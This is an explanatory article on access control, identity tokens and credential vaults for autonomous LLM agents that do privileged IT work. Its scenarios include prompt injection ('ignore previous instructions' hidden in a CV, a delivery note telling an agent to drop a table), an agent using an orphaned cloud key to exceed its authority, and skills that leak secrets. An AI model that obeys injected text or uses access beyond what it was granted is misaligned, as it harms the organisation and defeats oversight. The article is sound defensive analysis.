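# Access control and session recording for autonomous software agents in computer operations

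## Privileged access management and what changes when the operator is an agent

Privileged access management (PAM) is the practices and products an organisation uses to control and record the use of its most powerful computer accounts. These privileged accounts, such as root on a Linux server, the owner of a database or the administrator of a cloud account, can change systems, data or other accounts in ways an ordinary user cannot. Vendors built PAM mainly around human system administrators. Organisations now give some of the administrators' work to software agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal with little supervision. An agent needs the same privileged accounts to do this work, but it behaves differently from both human administrators and older automation.

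### Why powerful accounts have their own controls

Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) describe a PAM system in detail in the publicly available *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*. They worked for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the research organisation MITRE, built three example systems in a laboratory from commercial products, and published the design as draft Special Publication 1800-18. NIST stopped developing the draft before finalising it, according to a planning note of July 2022, but it is still useful as a list of the components of a PAM system.

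The draft lists three sources of harm from privileged accounts. Outside attackers target these accounts because a single one gives access to many systems and can turn off other protections. Disgruntled employees sometimes use their own or a colleague's account for theft or sabotage, occasionally after they have left. Honest administrators also make mistakes, which do more damage when the account can do anything. The draft cites estimates that tie misuse of privilege to as many as 80 percent of data breaches, a figure best read as an upper bound.

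Shared passwords make this worse. In one of the draft's scenarios, an administrator adds an account for a new application to an existing database after logging in with a password that several colleagues also know. If the change is wrong, the investigator has to search logs and interview the administrators to learn who made it and how.

### One session, from request to review

Take an ordinary night-time job. At two in the morning a monitoring system raises an alert: the disk under a shop's orders database is 92 percent full and will fill before the office opens, at which point the database will stop accepting orders. Three target systems matter:

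- On the Linux host that runs the database, an operator can see which files are growing and delete or compress old logs.
- In the database, an operator can find the tables that are growing and remove rows the business no longer needs.
- In the cloud account that supplies the disk, an operator can enlarge it, at a price.

The permissions needed for routine maintenance can also allow destructive actions. An account that can delete old logs on the host can often delete the transaction log that the database needs to recover after a crash. An account that removes expired rows may also be able to empty the orders table. A cloud role that can enlarge a disk may also be able to delete it.

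When a human administrator takes the alert, she signs in to the PAM system with a username, a password and a one-time passcode from her phone. The system checks her against an identity store reserved for privileged users. She then requests a session on the Linux host, and the system approves requests according to stored policy rules, which set who may reach which system and for how long, for example four hours. For sensitive changes, an organisation can add two-person control, which requires a second person to review the change before it takes effect.

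The system then needs the host's administrative password, which is kept in a vault, a protected store of the current passwords for all managed accounts. The session management component fetches the password and uses it on her behalf, so she never has to see it. In one of the laboratory builds, the password changed as soon as each session closed, so any earlier copy stopped working.

She connects to the host through a session broker, which can restrict the connection, for instance to a text terminal or certain applications. She finds months of old logs, compresses them, and checks that the disk has room. The monitoring component logs her activity and raises an alert if something looks abnormal, and a recorder can keep the whole session. The activity logs go to a central security system that compares them with events elsewhere. If the orders application fails in the morning, her manager can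 replay the recording to see which commands she ran.

In account sharing, many administrators use one privileged account through a broker that tracks who is using it. The draft also describes account escalation, in which the system temporarily raises an administrator's own account to privileged status. In the laboratory build that used escalation, administrators connected directly to the host, so the record depended on how thoroughly the host logged its own activity.

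The session above uses ten of the draft's fourteen capabilities: the identity store, multi-factor login, user interface, policy management, password management, session management, vault, session monitoring, session replay and central logging. The other four work in the background. Automated discovery searches the organisation for unregistered privileged accounts. Emergency access lets unanticipated users in during a crisis. Replication keeps the PAM system available. User behaviour analytics compares activity with a baseline for the organisation, job role or individual employee. The laboratory left this capability out because its small network produced too little data to show a pattern.

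### Scripts, service accounts and agents

PAM has always covered software as well as people. Waltermire and colleagues note that its users "may be human or systems, such as applications". A program usually logs in through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, and the program is often a fixed script. For example, a script for the orders host might delete files more than thirty days old from one directory every night. Anyone can read the script beforehand, list what it does and grant exactly the permissions it needs.

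An agent has no such list. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. For the orders job, the agent might start by sending the model the alert, its instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run one operation, such as listing the largest directories on the host. The agent runs it and adds the output to what the model has already received. The model then produces the next call, perhaps a query for table sizes, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it. Under the definition in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent acts on decisions made at inference time, while the model is running.

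With an agent, there is no finished program to inspect before granting permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it has already read text that strangers may have written.

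| | Administrator | Script with a service account | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the steps | The administrator, during the work | The programmer, beforehand | The model, during the work |
| Usual proof of identity | Password and phone passcode | Stored key or password | Often a stored key; in newer designs, a short-lived token |
| What can redirect the work | Deceiving the person | Changing the code or exploiting a flaw in it | Text that the agent reads |
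| Who answers for an error | The named user | The script's owner | Unsettled: the person who set the task, the agent's owner, or both |

Many agents log in with service accounts, and the login works. But service accounts were tolerable because somebody could read the code of the program using them, and an agent does not offer that guarantee.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that they change what it does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a company that asks a model to score CVs. One applicant includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. He explains that this is hard to fix because a language model receives one stream of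 text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in line between instruction and data. In a database query, by contrast, a programmer can mark user input as data, and the engine will then never execute it.

On the orders host, an attacker might reach the agent through a delivery note. A customer with no account on the host or the database types into the note field that the archive table is corrupt and that maintenance staff should drop it to free space. The shop's application copies the note into its log, which the agent reads at two in the morning to find out why the disk is filling.

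Agents can't disregard every instruction they encounter during a task without losing much of their usefulness. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation and the company's own repair guide, and both reach it as text mid-task. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with software that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers do this all the time, but they identify the address each script came from and confine it accordingly, two protections that agents mostly lack.

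The older name for this failure is the confused deputy, a program that another party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. Suppose a backup program is allowed to read every file on a server and copies files for any user who asks. A user who cannot open the payroll file can then get a copy of it. The programmer can fix this by making the program check the requester's own rights first. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so no comparable fix exists, and he advises designers to work on limiting the damage. He recommends assuming, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. For the orders agent, that means assuming an anonymous customer can enter commands directly into the database.

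### What PAM takes for granted about its users

Investigations depend on the user name in a session record. When the operator is an agent, that name may belong to an account that a dozen agents share. Even a name unique to one agent does not identify the person who set the task.

Logging in is also awkward for agents. The laboratory builds all used a passcode from a mobile phone, but an agent running unattended has nobody to read the phone, so developers commonly give it a permanent key instead. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for AI agents, points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can use it.

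A four-hour limit restricts an agent less than a person typing, because the agent works faster. An agent that runs one command every five seconds gets through 2,880 in that time, more than a manager will replay. Asking a person to approve each step still leaves people with the burden of review, and NIST warns that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" by reflex.

Behavioural baselines and role-based permissions both depend on a fairly predictable job. A database administrator does similar things from week to week. An agent with the same instructions may fix a full disk by compressing logs on Monday and by querying table sizes and enlarging the disk on Thursday, without anything being wrong on either night. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists among its open questions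 how to give an agent least privilege, meaning only the permissions its task needs, when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will do.

Personal accountability is the easiest assumption to overlook because it isn't a component. One of the goals Waltermire and colleagues list is to encourage it. Administrators who know they are being recorded have a reason to be careful, because misuse could damage their careers. Recording an agent still helps investigators, but the organisation can't count on it to deter the agent. In practice, that restraint has to come from tighter permissions and from the person who answers for the agent.

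### Four threats

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) named privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps among the risks of agents when it announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries. These are effects, but it is better to choose controls by cause, because a control that works against one cause may do nothing about another.

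An agent can cause damage through ordinary error, without any attack, as when it mistakes a database's transaction log for an old text log and deletes it. Agents also tend to use more privilege than a step requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases, although a less privileged tool would often have been enough. Narrow permissions limit the damage from such errors, and a good recording speeds the repair.

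An outsider can manipulate the agent, as when it drops the archive table because of the delivery note. The agent's identity is genuine and its session is valid, so checking either one reveals no problem. Only a limit on what the session can do, enforced outside the model, is sure to hold.

Someone who steals an agent's credentials may never touch the agent itself. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists what agents carry, including keys for outside services, session tokens and one-time passwords taken from email, and finds that developers still handle these secrets in improvised ways. NIST has found keys and tokens left readable in configuration files, notes and logs. Vaults and short-lived credentials address this threat directly, but they do very little when a delivery note manipulates an agent, because the agent then uses its proper credential through the proper channel.

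NIST says that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or pick up orphaned credentials while pursuing its goal. Suppose an agent responding to a disk-space alert has no right to enlarge the disk. While looking for large files, it finds an old cloud key in a deployment script and uses it to enlarge the disk anyway. This is hard to catch because the outcome looks like success: the alert clears and orders keep arriving. Restricting the agent's own account would not have prevented it. The organisation would have had to find and revoke the old key beforehand.

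### Authority for a session or for an action

Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) argues that organisations already own the right tools. Okta sells identity and PAM products, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is worth considering. The paper argues that temporary access, session recording, vaults and least privilege matter more with agents, and that the identity in the record must change. An agent acts for somebody, so the user of a session is now a pair, one human and one agent, and every log entry should name both.

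The post supports this with a working demonstration. A security analyst logged in with multi-factor authentication and asked an agent to investigate a production server in Okta's laboratory. The system exchanged the analyst's login for a token identifying both the analyst and the agent, checked it against policy, and issued a short-lived certificate that the agent could use but never held in readable form. A gateway, the only network route to the server, made the connection, created a temporary account on the server, and removed the account when the session ended. Getting from the analyst's browser to a command line took 37 seconds.

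The most instructive part of the demonstration tested the agent's limits. The agent was supposed to read without changing anything, and a policy in the server's operating system restricted it to a list of permitted commands. When the testers asked it to read the file of password hashes, the model refused on its own. When they asked for a process's memory map, a plausible request in an investigation, the model agreed after a few attempts, but the operating system blocked the command. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model, though it comes from a single vendor demonstration on a job that required no changes. The orders agent has to delete or alter something to be useful, so a list that permits deletion must also specify what the agent may delete.

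Several papers argue that an agent's actions should be authorised individually. *Faramesh* (2026) objects that an agent's identity stays constant while its actions vary, so an agent with valid credentials can do anything they permit without a further check. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) calls traditional privileged access management human-centric because it verifies a person and then opens a session for a period. It proposes tying each credential to a single-use transaction instead. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise calls for separate authorisation of every tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions granted in advance suit agents badly, because an agent does not know beforehand which tool or object its task will require, and that the system should decide when it sees the proposed call. For example, an agent that needed to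 delete a file would request permission to delete that file at that moment, rather than hold a general right to delete files on the host for an hour.

Checking every action has its own weaknesses. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) observes that the user faces the most prompts when a person does the checking, whereas the original decision is never revisited when access is granted for a whole session. Software that checks each call separately can miss a harmful sequence. *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that a manipulated agent can stay within its permissions at each step and still depart from the task. Reading customer records and sending a diagnostic file to a supplier may each be legitimate, but doing the first and then the second can leak data.

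The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since Okta's operating-system policy already evaluates individual commands. They disagree mainly about when someone writes the rule, and whether the decision can take account of the task, the exact arguments and the agent's earlier actions. A list fixed in advance worked well for a read-only investigation. For the orders agent, whoever writes the list would have to predict which files and rows will be safe to remove on a future night, so the critics have the stronger argument in that case.

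NIST has not settled the matter. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still invites comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

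## Agent identities and the people they act for

Every check on an agent, whether it covers a whole session or one command, starts from the name on the account. Suppose Judith Huber, the on-call administrator for the orders database, gets a disk alert at two in the morning, signs in and hands the job to an agent. Fourteen minutes later, the agent deletes several million rows from the order archive. The name recorded in the database log for that deletion depends on how the agent logged in, and a missing name is very hard to reconstruct later.

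### Three accounts and the log lines they produce

The agent can use Huber's own account, a service account that it shares with other agents, or an account of its own with a link to Huber. Shortened, the log lines look like this:

| Arrangement | Line in the database log |
|---|---|
| Borrowed user account | `02:14:09 user=jhuber DELETE FROM order_archive` |
| Shared service account | `02:14:09 user=svc_dbops DELETE FROM order_archive` |
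| Separate agent identity linked to a person | `02:14:09 user=disk_agent_7f3a for=jhuber DELETE FROM order_archive` |

With the borrowed account, the log line is identical to the one Huber would have produced by typing the command, so neither she nor an investigator can prove whether she typed it. Controls meant for agents also fail. A rule that lets people but not agents delete archive rows at night can't be enforced when both use the same account, and suspending that account locks Huber out in the middle of the incident. Even so, NIST says people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. A stronger login doesn't help if the agent can use it. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, told a 2026 conference that a service can't determine whether a person or an agent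 approved an action if it receives only a valid password or passkey.

When agents share an account, its records can show that software deleted database rows, but not which agent did it or at whose request. The account must also have every permission that any of those agents needs. A misbehaving agent is hard to stop on its own, because revoking the shared credential stops every agent that uses it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one host may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. They also identified credential revocation as an area that needs more work.

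A separate identity solves these problems, but producing the log line in the table takes some engineering, because databases generally record one user name per session. The PostgreSQL database has an extra field for an application name, but the connecting program fills it in, so a manipulated agent could write anything there. The `for=jhuber` part has to come from a component the agent doesn't control. In Okta's demonstration, for example, the gateway created a temporary account on the server for each session, and an organisation can keep its own record of which person each account was acting for.

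On a Linux host, the audit system can store two user IDs with each event: the account the process runs under and the account that originally logged in. The login ID stays the same when a program switches users. If Huber logs in and starts the agent under the agent's own account, the event records both the agent's ID and Huber's. If a monitoring service starts the agent at boot, the login ID is unset because nobody has logged in.

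### How the agent proves which program it is

An account of its own is worth little if the agent logs in to it with a permanent key that others can copy. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a specification for giving running programs, which it calls workloads, identities that other systems can check cryptographically. SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. For the disk agent it would work in five steps:

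1. The team that runs the identity system registers a name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/ops/disk-agent`, together with the facts a program must match to receive it. These might be the user account it runs under, its container image or a hash of its program file.
2. A SPIRE helper process on the host proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider signs for that virtual machine.
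3. The disk agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It presents no password or key.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's account, image and file hash.
5. If these match the registration, the agent receives a private key and a certificate that contains its name. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it before it expires.

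Checking a program by its observable properties in this way is called attestation. How precisely it identifies a program depends on which properties are registered. Many agents are Python programs, so the running executable is the Python interpreter. If the registration checks only the account and the interpreter's hash, any Python script run under that account gets the disk agent's name, including one the agent has just written. Checking the container image is a better test, but attestation still doesn't cover the text the model has read, so an agent that obeys the customer's delivery note keeps its valid certificate.

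Two copies of the agent started from one image also get the same name unless somebody gives them different ones. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers discussed this problem at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many internet standards. They discussed how loosely existing practice separates the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. The software's name is enough to apply a policy, but an investigator usually wants to know which instance acted, so the log should also contain something unique to the instance, such as the serial number of its certificate.

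### A token that names the person and the agent

SPIFFE establishes which program is calling, but not whom it is acting for. Most designs use OAuth to establish that. OAuth is the standard behind the familiar screen on which a user lets one application use her data in another. When she approves, the application receives an access token, which it presents to the service in place of her password. The identity consultancy IDMWORKS notes that OAuth's designers planned for this single step from user to application, whereas an agent has to carry authority for one task through a series of systems.

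An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF finished in 2020 as RFC 8693, comes closer to what agents need. When Huber signs in, she receives a token of her own. The agent sends that token to the organisation's token server as the "subject token", together with its own token as the "actor token", the name of the system it wants to reach and the permissions it wants there. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and that its policy lets this agent act for Huber. Her token can itself include a field, `may_act`, that names who may act for her. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token with contents like these:

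```
{
  "iss": "shop-token-server",
  "sub": "jhuber",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/ops/disk-agent" },
  "aud": "orders-db-gateway",
  "scope": "archive:read archive:delete",
  "iat": 1794449400,
  "exp": 1794449700,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(hash of the agent's public key)" }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the server that issued the token. `sub`, the subject, is the person whose authority is in use, and `act`, the actor, is the agent using it. `aud`, the audience, is the only system that should accept the token, here a gateway in front of the database. `scope` lists the permissions. The two long numbers are the times of issue and expiry in seconds, 300 apart, so the token lasts five minutes. The gateway can now log the names of both the person and the agent from a source the agent can't edit.

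Support for token exchange doesn't guarantee this result. RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the server issues a token with Huber as the subject and no `act` field. The gateway then can't distinguish the agent from Huber, which is the same problem as when the agent borrows Huber's account. A buyer should therefore ask to see a token before accepting that a product supports delegation.

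The exchange also requires a fresh login from Huber, and there is none if the monitoring system starts the agent while she is asleep. She could approve a long-lasting delegation in advance, but it would then exist every night, even when no disk is filling. Or the agent could act under its own authority, with Huber registered as its owner. For jobs that an alert starts, registered ownership seems the more accurate record, because Huber is responsible for the agent but didn't request the particular deletion. This holds only if the log keeps owner and requester in separate fields.

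Putting a person's name in every token reduces that person's privacy. Flanagan points out that a service can verify an agent's authority for an action without learning who granted it, and she worries about identifiers that would let several services piece together what one person is doing. The shop needs Huber's name in its own database log, but the cloud provider needs to know only that the shop has authorised the request, so a pseudonym that only the shop can resolve would be enough. OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, already allows a different pseudonym for each service.

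### Tying the token to its holder's key

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. If the agent prints the token above into a debugging log, anyone who reads the log within the five minutes can delete archive rows, and the record will attribute the deletions to Huber and the disk agent.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9449, ties a token to a key. The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it requests a token, it signs a short message with that key, and the server writes a hash of the public key into the token's `cnf` field. For every request after that, the agent must sign a new message containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The gateway checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the hash in the token, and that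 the message is recent. Someone who has copied only the token can't produce the signature.

DPoP works with web requests. For other encrypted connections, a related standard (RFC 8705) ties the token to the certificate that the agent uses to connect. Neither standard helps against prompt injection, or against an intruder who controls the agent's process and can therefore make it sign whatever is needed.

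### From person to agent to sub-agent

Agents increasingly delegate parts of their work to sub-agents. The disk agent, for example, might keep the database job and start a sub-agent to deal with old logs on the host. The sub-agent should have only the permissions that every person and agent above it holds and has passed on, and that the organisation allows for that kind of agent.

| Step | Permissions |
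|---|---|
| Huber holds | read tables, delete archive rows, delete orders, compress logs, delete logs, enlarge disk |
| Huber passes on | read tables, delete archive rows, compress logs, enlarge disk |
| Upper limit for the disk agent | read tables, delete archive rows, compress logs, delete logs |
| The disk agent can use | read tables, delete archive rows, compress logs |
| The disk agent passes on | read tables, compress logs |
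| Upper limit for the log sub-agent | compress logs, delete logs |
| The log sub-agent can use | compress logs |

Enlarging the disk drops out because the organisation doesn't let this agent touch the cloud account, even though Huber passed the permission on. Deleting logs drops out because Huber kept it back, even though both agents could hold it. Write *E* for the permissions a party can use, *D* for what the party above passes on and *L* for the organisation's upper limit. Each step then follows the same rule:

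*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ ∩ *D*ₙ ∩ *L*ₙ

*E*₀ is the set of permissions Huber holds. An intersection contains only what all the intersected sets share, so permissions can shrink or stay the same along the chain but never grow.

The intersection also protects against a confused deputy. If a support clerk who may only read the orders database asks the disk agent to delete rows, the agent gets only read access for that request.

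In token exchange, each step in the chain produces a new token, and the `act` fields nest. The log sub-agent's token has Huber as the subject and the sub-agent as the current actor, with the disk agent nested inside as a previous actor. RFC 8693 treats previous actors as information only, so a service must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The host therefore can't work out the intersection from the nested names. The token server has to calculate it at every exchange and write the result into `scope`, but the standard leaves the policy for doing this to whoever runs the server. If that policy is careless, the server will issue a broader token than it received.

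The disk agent could also skip the exchange and give the sub-agent its own token. The sub-agent would then have the disk agent's full permissions, and its actions would be logged as the disk agent's. Binding the token to a key prevents this unless the disk agent also hands over the key.

Governments face the same problem when agents act for citizens. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank says every grant of authority should record, among other things, the principal, the grantor, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity and whether the actor may delegate further. The token above covers most of this, but it has no field that forbids further delegation, and its permissions are crude, since `archive:delete` covers every row in the archive. Another finished extension, Rich Authorization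 Requests (RFC 9396), lets the agent request a narrower permission, such as one to delete archive rows older than seven years. Eichholtzer says existing public systems are strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but a way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority is still "to be built".

### Agents that exist for seconds

Staff accounts change slowly. A manager requests access when somebody joins, and a review every few months removes what is out of date. The log sub-agent, by contrast, may exist for four seconds. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, describes the resulting problems. Identities outlive their agents, unused credentials remain where somebody could find them, and an agent's abilities change while its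 permissions do not. His group had planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents but wrote a separate one instead.

Registering each sub-agent separately is impractical at this speed. SPIRE's helper fetches new registrations every few seconds by default, so a sub-agent could finish before its registration arrived. It makes more sense to register each kind of agent once, in advance, and give each instance a certificate when it starts. Records of each instance then have to be kept after it ends, or an investigator who finds its name in the log won't be able to trace it.

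Expiry times need attention too, because a sub-agent that takes a five-minute token and finishes in four seconds leaves the token valid for another 296 seconds. If the token is bound to a private key held only in the sub-agent's memory, the key disappears with the process and the leftover token is useless.

### Agents that run under a user's account

Much of this machinery is designed for agents that run on a server the organisation manages. But many agents run on somebody's laptop, started from a terminal under that person's account. The operating system then treats the agent as that person, so the agent can read their files, including the SSH keys in their home directory and any tokens that cloud tools have stored there, and use their logged-in sessions. If Huber runs the disk agent this way, every connection it makes to the host, the database and the cloud account will look like hers.

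NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action to somebody who denies it. It also makes a central register of agents hard to keep and encourages people to store permanent credentials in local files. Attestation helps little if the user account is what it checks. NIST expects local agents to remain in use because developers like them, and recommends running them in a hardened environment or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

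Creating a second account on the laptop for the agent is an easier first step. The agent then appears under its own name in local logs and can't read files restricted to Huber's account. The separation fails if she copies her keys to the agent's account to finish a job, which she may be tempted to do late at night. Agents can also ask for credentials. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol through which agents discover and call external tools, has a feature called elicitation for requesting more input from the user during a task. NIST warns that somebody could use it to obtain a password, and notes that the protocol advises against using it for sensitive information.

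### Finished standards and drafts

An organisation can build most of this arrangement today. The gaps are in carrying identity and authority across many systems.

| Mechanism | What it does for an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 (RFC 6749) | Gives software limited access on a person's behalf | Finished, 2012 |
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Puts the person and the agent in one token | Finished, 2020 |
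| Certificate-bound tokens (RFC 8705) | Ties a token to the holder's certificate | Finished, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Describes permissions in detail | Finished, 2023 |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Ties a token to the holder's key | Finished, 2023 |
| SPIFFE | Identifies a running program | Published specification of an open-source project, outside the IETF |
| OAuth 2.1 | Consolidates OAuth; MCP builds on it | Draft in February 2026 |
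| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Carries program identity between systems | In development in August 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's login service vouch for a user to another application | In development in August 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries the authority for a request along a chain of services | In development in August 2026 |

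The drafts matter most for delegation chains. NIST describes Transaction Tokens as an attempt to ensure that authority narrows as one party passes it to the next, which token exchange leaves to local policy. Work on tracing delegation between agents is at an even earlier stage. Flanagan mentions a session on it at the same IETF meeting, in a format engineers use to explore a subject before committing to a standard.

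In August 2026, NIST still referred readers to a draft on token management, but on 15 September NIST (2026) announced finished guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

### NIST's questions and the state of its project

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, consisted largely of questions. They asked which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should last or change with each task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also asked what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, how to handle agents that act on somebody's behalf, and how to trace their actions back to a person's authorisation. One of the harder questions was whether a user is entitled to see the result when an agent merges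 data from several sources. The intersection rule doesn't answer this, because each permission may be in order even when the combined data reveals something new.

On 27 August, NIST followed with a post, *Back to the Future*, that drew on the comments. It criticises five practices: sharing credentials with agents, using permanent keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts and relying too heavily on human approval. It argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to whoever operates them, and that existing standards are a good enough starting point.

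Respondents were divided over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and the larger group favoured adapting them. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, and Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, discussed the feedback at the conference where Forrest spoke. The concept paper covered only agents inside an enterprise, but the NCCoE has since decided to cover consumers' agents as well.

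The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth (2026) and three co-authors, appeared on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises its ten tenets. Under these tenets, each agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The tenets also call for minimal, temporary access and tamper-evident records. NIST concedes that current standards and products don't fully meet every tenet.

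In mid-November the NCCoE was still reviewing comments on a rolling basis. Its project page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the concept paper's "AI", because a September 2026 executive order changed the term for federal agencies. The NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory from commercial products, in the same 1800 series as the unfinished PAM draft of 2018.

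## Credential vaults that keep secrets from the agent

A token that names both Judith Huber and the disk agent works only on systems that accept such tokens. Many databases, hosts and outside services still expect a password, an SSH key or an API key (a fixed string that a program sends to identify itself). In conventional PAM, a vault keeps that secret while the agent works, but many vaults also give it to anyone authorized to request it, which is a poor arrangement when the requester is an agent.

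### Storage, checkout and rotation

A vault encrypts each secret and stores it with the name of the account it opens and the rules on who may use it. The decryption key is kept separately, often in a dedicated hardware device or split into shares held by several people, so a thief who copies the vault's disk can't read the secrets. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, describes two ways to use a vault in its requirements for privileged access management (PAM). A person or program can connect through the PAM system, which opens and monitors the session, or a machine can fetch a credential from the vault and use it to log in to another machine.

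In a checkout, the vault releases a password to a user for a limited time. BeyondTrust, which sells PAM products, suggests a limit as short as one hour for the riskiest accounts. When the time runs out, the user has to request the password again. Some organisations also require approval before the vault releases it.

The time limit doesn't stop a user from reusing a password they have already written down. To end the access, the vault has to change the password on the target system, which is called rotation. The vault logs in to the database with its own account, sets a new random password and stores it. It does this either when the user returns the old password or on a schedule. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine*, part of the documentation for its widely used Vault product, covers scheduled rotation for fixed database accounts. After rotation, anyone who tries the old password gets an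 error, and so does any script that hasn't been changed to fetch the new one.

### How a secret spreads once an agent has it

When a person checks out a password, they paste it into a login prompt and the vault changes it afterwards. An agent that checks one out through a tool call receives it as a tool result, which the agent's software adds to the transcript. The software then sends the transcript to the model again at every later step, often to servers that another company runs.

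The agent's ordinary work can create more copies of the password. The disk agent might write a clean-up script with the password in its connection settings. If the script fails, the error message may repeat those settings, and a logging service will store the message. The agent might also save a note in its long-term memory on how to reach the orders database, including the password, and retrieve it next month. Rotating the password eventually makes all these copies useless, but an agent that has saved an old password may keep trying it until the database locks the account.

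A secret can get into the transcript even if the agent never checks it out of the vault. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from the logs of an agent session. The agent ran `ps`, which lists running programs, to debug an experiment. The listing included the full command that had started the experiment, with a cloud API key in it as a fallback value. Nobody had typed the key into the conversation, and a scanner looking for lines such as `api_key=` would probably have missed it.

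Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide this kind of exposure into a chain of five stages:

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters a message, prompt, source file or tool configuration. Huber pastes the database password into the disk agent's instructions.
2. Propagation: the system copies it into the model's context, conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
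3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or a plain model error causes the agent to disclose or misuse it. The customer's delivery note asks for the connection settings.
4. Execution: somebody uses the secret to read, change or delete data, or to reach further systems.
5. Persistence: the secret keeps working outside the original agent and session, because nobody has revoked it.

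Most research on agent security concerns the trigger, and no known defence stops every prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues therefore concentrate on introduction and propagation, which a designer can rule out by never letting a reusable secret reach the model or the program around it. The delivery note can't extract a password from a transcript that doesn't contain one. They also make clear that protecting the secret doesn't control what an agent does with the access.

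### Leaks in published agent skills

The best count of such leaks covers agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people publish for others to add to their agents. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. Keyword searches and code analysis left 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials, three times with a normal request and three times with a malicious instruction hidden in the material the skill would read. They then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

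Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, or 3.1 percent of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. The author intended harm in 83 of these skills. The other 437 leaked secrets through carelessness, and 1,007 of their 1,371 issues came from printed output, mostly debugging statements. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens. This does little damage on a developer's own screen, but agent software captures printed output and adds it to the model's context, where a later question or injected instruction can retrieve it.

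Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three normal runs but did leak when the material contained hidden instructions. Most of them would have passed a test that used only harmless inputs.

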